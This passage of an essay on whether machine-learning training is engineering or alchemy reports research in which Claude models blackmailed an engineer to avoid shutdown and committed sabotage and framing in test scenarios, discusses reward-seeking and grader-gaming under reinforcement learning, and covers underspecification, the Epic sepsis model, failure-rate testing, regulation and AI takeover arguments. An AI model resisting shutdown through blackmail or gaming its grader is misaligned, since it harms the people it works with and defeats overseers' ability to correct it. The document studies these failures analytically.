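Anthropic has gone further in testing explanations of misconduct. In an invented scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such conduct, it had spread from training in other skills, or the safety training had left gaps. They favour the last. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the scenario required the model to act on its own and use software tools.

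They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
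| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training had surprisingly little effect, although every example showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. Adding reasons made a large difference. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet these examples worked as well as the largest set with one twenty-eighth of the text.

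Kutasov and colleagues also found that the step that mattered in making the advice examples was the final rewriting of the answers to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The critics of 2018 had asked for this sort of ablation study.

A low score on the test can still be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on similar scenarios had made the test less useful for detecting broader misbehavior.

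The results were useful, but the researchers didn't predict them. The researchers call several of them surprising and say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, which limits how well they can predict what will happen in new settings. Most of the experiments also used older or smaller Claude models.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgment of people who know the models well, rather than a measured failure rate. The team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, partly because it needs to investigate real incidents and anticipate the effects of training.

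*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence against the view that training is more art than science. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

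Both findings can be true. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could try many ideas and keep what worked. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that went wrong.

### Predicting which traits will spread

A more ambitious approach is to calculate how reinforcement learning will change a model's behavior. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some trait, such as a confident tone, and that 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. If an update makes every correct answer 10% more likely relative to the wrong ones, the trait's share rises only to about 20.15%. After 200 such updates it would be 62%, if the other numbers stayed the same. The confident tone would spread because it correlates with correct answers, even though the training never rewards it directly.

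Biologists use the Price equation to split the change in an average trait into selection, which depends on how strongly the trait correlates with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself as it is passed on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. To remove the transmission part, the researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 updates.

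That is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation is a mathematical identity and has to hold if the measurements are good. To forecast a trait several hundred updates ahead, someone would also need to know how the trait's connection with success will change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to replace qualitative arguments about training pressures with measurements, and they tested the framework on several training setups and models. The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing it.

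If 1,000 updates cover 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 updates' worth of reinforcement, but if they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets only one. A strategy that works on every kind of task is reinforced by all 1,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

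Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made good behaviour generalise further. This is consistent with the prediction, since varied training should favour any general strategy that earns rewards, wanted or not. Whether it promotes good behaviour then depends on whether the rewards can be gamed.

Evidence from complete training runs is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear in it. This was a course project on one model, and the two models' training differed in many ways. But anyone who uses the theory to predict a model's behavior will have to explain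 why the effect appeared in only one of them.

### Which stage is closer to engineering?

Pretraining is closer to engineering, mainly because developers can say in advance what result they expect. Marin's forecasts came within 1% of the final loss. The teams behind recent models have software that detects a loss spike and restarts the run, though during the K2-Horizon run people still had to decide 40 times how far back to go. Much of this works for unknown reasons, as is often the case in engineering.

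Post-training is predictable in some respects too. Researchers have forecast later pass rates by fitting curves to part of a reinforcement learning run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) extrapolated the final change in a model's weights from an early part of training. This shortcut was up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But these results concern problems with checkable answers, and a model that reaches its expected score in mathematics can still flatter its users.

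Researchers studying a model's conduct can afford to repeat fine-tuning on 3 million tokens with one ingredient removed, whereas nobody would retrain a 375-billion-weight model just to find out whether a rollback had been necessary. Anthropic's experiments therefore provide more evidence about causes than most accounts of loss spikes do. To match what Marin does for pretraining, a developer would have to publish a forecast, before post-training begins, of how often the finished model will misbehave in situations unlike its training. Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor *Teaching Claude Why* contains such a forecast.

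## Reliability where mistakes are costly

A good test score is less reassuring when a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their freedom, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test. The same training procedure can also produce many networks that score alike on held-out data but behave differently in use, a problem researchers call underspecification.

If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a network can tell them apart by the animal or by the ground. Either way, it will get a perfect score on held-out photographs from the same collection. The random seed may determine which of the two it learns, and nobody will notice the difference until someone tests the network on a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach.

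### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, 30 times. They tested all 80 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on heavily distorted copies, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

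| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The 50 ResNets scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures and half a point apart on ordinary ones. Picking the network with the best score on ordinary pictures would hardly have helped to find one that did well on distorted pictures, because the two scores had little or no relationship.

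Still, most of the failure was common to all the networks. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of that. BiT, a larger model trained on more data, did far better on pixelated images, but its accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more between seeds than ResNet-50's did.

The medical evidence is less clear. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start. The networks' scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Small samples make scores noisier, and there were only 287 pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But a statistical check suggested that sample size did not fully explain the difference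 (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

The evidence is weak for skin conditions. Ten networks varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four skin types the researchers checked. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, but with four checks there is an 11% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck. The researchers call these results exploratory.

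The kidney example shows how a network can learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Using the hospital records of about 700,000 patients, the team trained 15 networks to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Such records reflect the hospital's routine as well as the patient's health. Staff usually take blood in the morning, so a test at another hour may mean that a doctor is already worried. When the team shifted the times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the networks did worse and their scores varied more. Some networks evidently relied on the routine more than others. The 15 networks included three designs, so seeds account for only part of the difference.

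Other failures would probably occur with any seed. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so a network retrained on that data would probably have the same flaw, and the remedy is better data.

Language models can be underspecified too. Five BERT models pretrained identically except for their random seeds differed by up to 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes. The top six models on the public leaderboard differed by less, even though they varied in size, design and training data. The later PolyPythias experiments also found that language models with similar scores often gave different answers. Neither result shows how large the problem is in today's biggest models, which developers can't afford to train ten times.

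### Two accurate models, opposite answers

Models can also disagree about people who closely resemble those in the test data. Suppose a bank has two classifiers, each 95% accurate on the same 10,000 loan applicants, so each is wrong about 500. If both are wrong about the same 500, they always agree. If their errors don't overlap, they give opposite answers for 1,000 people, or 10%. The bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, but in the second, the decision for those 1,000 people depends on which classifier the bank happened to install.

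*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) names the problem of similarly accurate models making conflicting predictions, and introduces ways to count the conflicts. It applies them to predictions of whether offenders will reoffend, and finds that models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree widely.

As *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) explains, the count depends on how much less accurate a rival model can be and still qualify. One measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of people whose answer changes when a single rival replaces the current model. The other, ambiguity, is the share whose answer changes under at least one rival. If three rivals each change the answer for a separate 4% of the bank's applicants, the discrepancy is 4% and the ambiguity is 12%.

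Comparing only the yes-or-no predictions of two models can miss disagreements between them. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate the risk in one case at 9.3% and 40.0%. If these were estimates of a patient's risk, a hospital that treats everyone above 50% would not treat the patient, whichever model it used. If it later decided to scan everyone above 20%, the patient would get a scan only if the hospital used the second model.

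### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside evaluations covering 922,754 cases and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

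Unstable training is an unlikely cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the first version as a penalized logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With the usual penalties, the data and the penalty strength determine the best weights, so the random seed hardly matters.

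Wong and colleagues suspect some of the choices made before training. The model used antibiotics as an input, but doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with detecting cases that a doctor had already spotted. Epic had also evaluated the model against labels that weren't based on clinical criteria. A better hyperparameter search would not have corrected these choices about what to predict and from what information.

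The model's performance also depended on where it was used. In the 2026 study, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. All four ran the same model, so the differences must come from the patients, the records and the way each hospital works.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits. For the last two columns, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

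| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But Epic changed the model type, addressed the earlier criticisms and added local fine-tuning all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. The comparison may also slightly favour the new version. Doctors saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

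Even the better model needs local testing. The threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. In Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis after the model first scores them. The model flags about 25 of those 41, along with roughly 160 patients who don't develop sepsis. The sites with the lowest AUROCs were large referral hospitals, where cases are more complicated and sepsis often starts later in the stay.

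In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

A hospital can measure a 40% miss rate with a few hundred cases, but much rarer failures take many more tests to measure. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 tests without a failure, someone can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

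If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, judging three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Even the sepsis evaluation, with 227,091 visits, could only have ruled out failure rates above about one in 76,000, assuming the model had made no mistakes. Aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing for that rate in the same way would require three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flying.

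Computers can run and grade millions of tests overnight when the right answers are known. But like the test-set guarantee discussed earlier, the guarantee holds only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. For example, three million runs in a simulator without fog can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in fog.

Engineers usually get around this problem by combining parts. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 flights and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million. Networks trained on the same data don't fail independently. Each ResNet-50 in the experiment above misclassified about 24% of ordinary pictures. If the errors were independent, two such networks would both misclassify about 5.8% of the pictures. But on average two of them disagreed on only 16% of the pictures, so both must have misclassified at least about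 16%. Multiplying the error rates would underestimate joint failures by a factor of almost three.

### Remedies and what they cost

An ensemble can still help. It averages the answers of several networks trained with different seeds, so the result depends less on any one seed. Ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and averaging can't correct an error that they all make.

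Disagreement between two networks can also show when to ask a person. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong 5% of the time and disagree about 8% of cases. If a doctor decides those cases, the classifiers are wrong about only 1.1% of the rest. But if they disagree about just 2%, most of their errors are shared, and they are wrong about 4.1% of the rest. Sending disagreements to a doctor therefore works best when the networks make different mistakes, though the doctor's time costs money.

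Stress tests look for failures that an ordinary test set would miss. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Testing each group separately, such as patients with different skin types.
- Testing on data from a changed source, such as a new camera.
- Changing one detail of an input, such as the time of a blood test, and checking that the answer changes only if it should.

To build a stress test, someone has to think of the condition first and then collect the data, which may be scarce, as with the 287 retina pictures. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model and found that results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly related, so a result on one test tells us little about results on another. They also advise treating a stress test result as evidence about one trained network rather than about the procedure used to train it.

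Developers could report their worst runs as well as the average. This takes many runs, because the experiments with 100 seeds described earlier suggest that a handful will usually miss a rare bad one. Reporting the worst runs matters most to a company that retrains its model every month. A hospital that uses one fixed network gains more from testing that network.

Monitoring after release can detect changes that nobody foresaw, but only after they have begun to affect people. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but the update had already reached users. Monitoring is harder in medicine, because a warning that helps prevent the predicted outcome can then look like a false alarm.

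### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act covers many of these points, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The accuracy and robustness rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of both and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

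The European Commission's *Annex IV* has a more specific documentation list, which includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods and data, the computing resources, and signed and dated test reports. Providers also have to give the accuracy for specific groups of people and a plan for monitoring after release. The list doesn't include random seeds, the number of training runs or the tuning budget. A provider could therefore complete it for a network that happened to score best out of 50 training runs, although the testing requirements might still expose a weakness.

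The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

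Retraining a medical device's network in effect produces a new network, but a full review of every update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore recommends that developers describe planned changes in advance, including how they will make and test them and what effects the changes may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For a network that reads retinal images, a plan might allow retraining for a new camera only if the new version also reaches a preset accuracy on every older camera. Setting the test beforehand makes it harder to choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

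Aviation goes furthest in trying to check the training process itself. Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching checks up the other. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by an avionics company and the EU's aviation safety agency, turns the V into a W by adding steps in the middle for managing the data, training the model and verifying the learning process. Engineers then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again. EASA calls this approach learning assurance.

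The hard part is deciding what counts as proof. EASA commissioned research into whether the data are representative, whether the model's performance will carry over to new data, and how robust the model is. As the section on theory explained, guarantees made before training are usually too weak to be useful, so tests will have to provide much of the proof.

EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as a first step, with a second proposal due in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

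### From craft to danger

In his 2017 speech, Rahimi said that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also compare today's AI developers to alchemists, because developers grow networks through training without understanding what they produce. They argue that if a machine much more capable than people turned out to have the wrong goals, people would not get a second chance to get it right.

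LeCun's reply, that working technology usually comes before its explanation, applies to medicine too. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. By then, doctors had seen its effects in millions of patients, which was a good reason to trust it.

Testing protects people only under the conditions tested. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative without establishing that it was safe in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Similarly, a network that works on four types of camera may fail on a fifth.

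Trained networks have one advantage over drugs, in that every copy of a network is identical. But a developer who repeats a training recipe may get a network that behaves differently, while a chemist who repeats a recipe correctly gets the same drug again.

For something like sepsis prediction, I think the reply to Rahimi largely succeeds.

Hospitals find out within days whether a patient developed sepsis, and they can test a model on their own records before using it and switch it off if it does badly. The case also suggests that using a well-understood method isn't enough. Epic's first model used logistic regression, which statisticians understand about as well as any method they have, but it still did poorly in many hospitals because statisticians can't tell from the theory whether antibiotics are a sensible input.

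The reply is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares. The 3/n rule works only if people can survive the failures they are counting and the tests resemble the situation that matters. A developer can test an AI system while people can still shut it down, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about how it would behave once people no longer could. No number of tests in the first situation gives a statistical guarantee about the second.

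But the premise that training is a craft isn't enough to support their conclusion. They must also assume that such a system will be built, that its goals will probably be wrong, and that tests on weaker systems will reveal too little to correct them. People who expect developers to learn enough from each generation of models to make the next one safe reject the last assumption. The Anthropic experiments in the previous section give some support to both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in familiar scenarios didn't carry over to very different ones, but the researchers discovered this by testing more widely, before any irreversible harm occurred.
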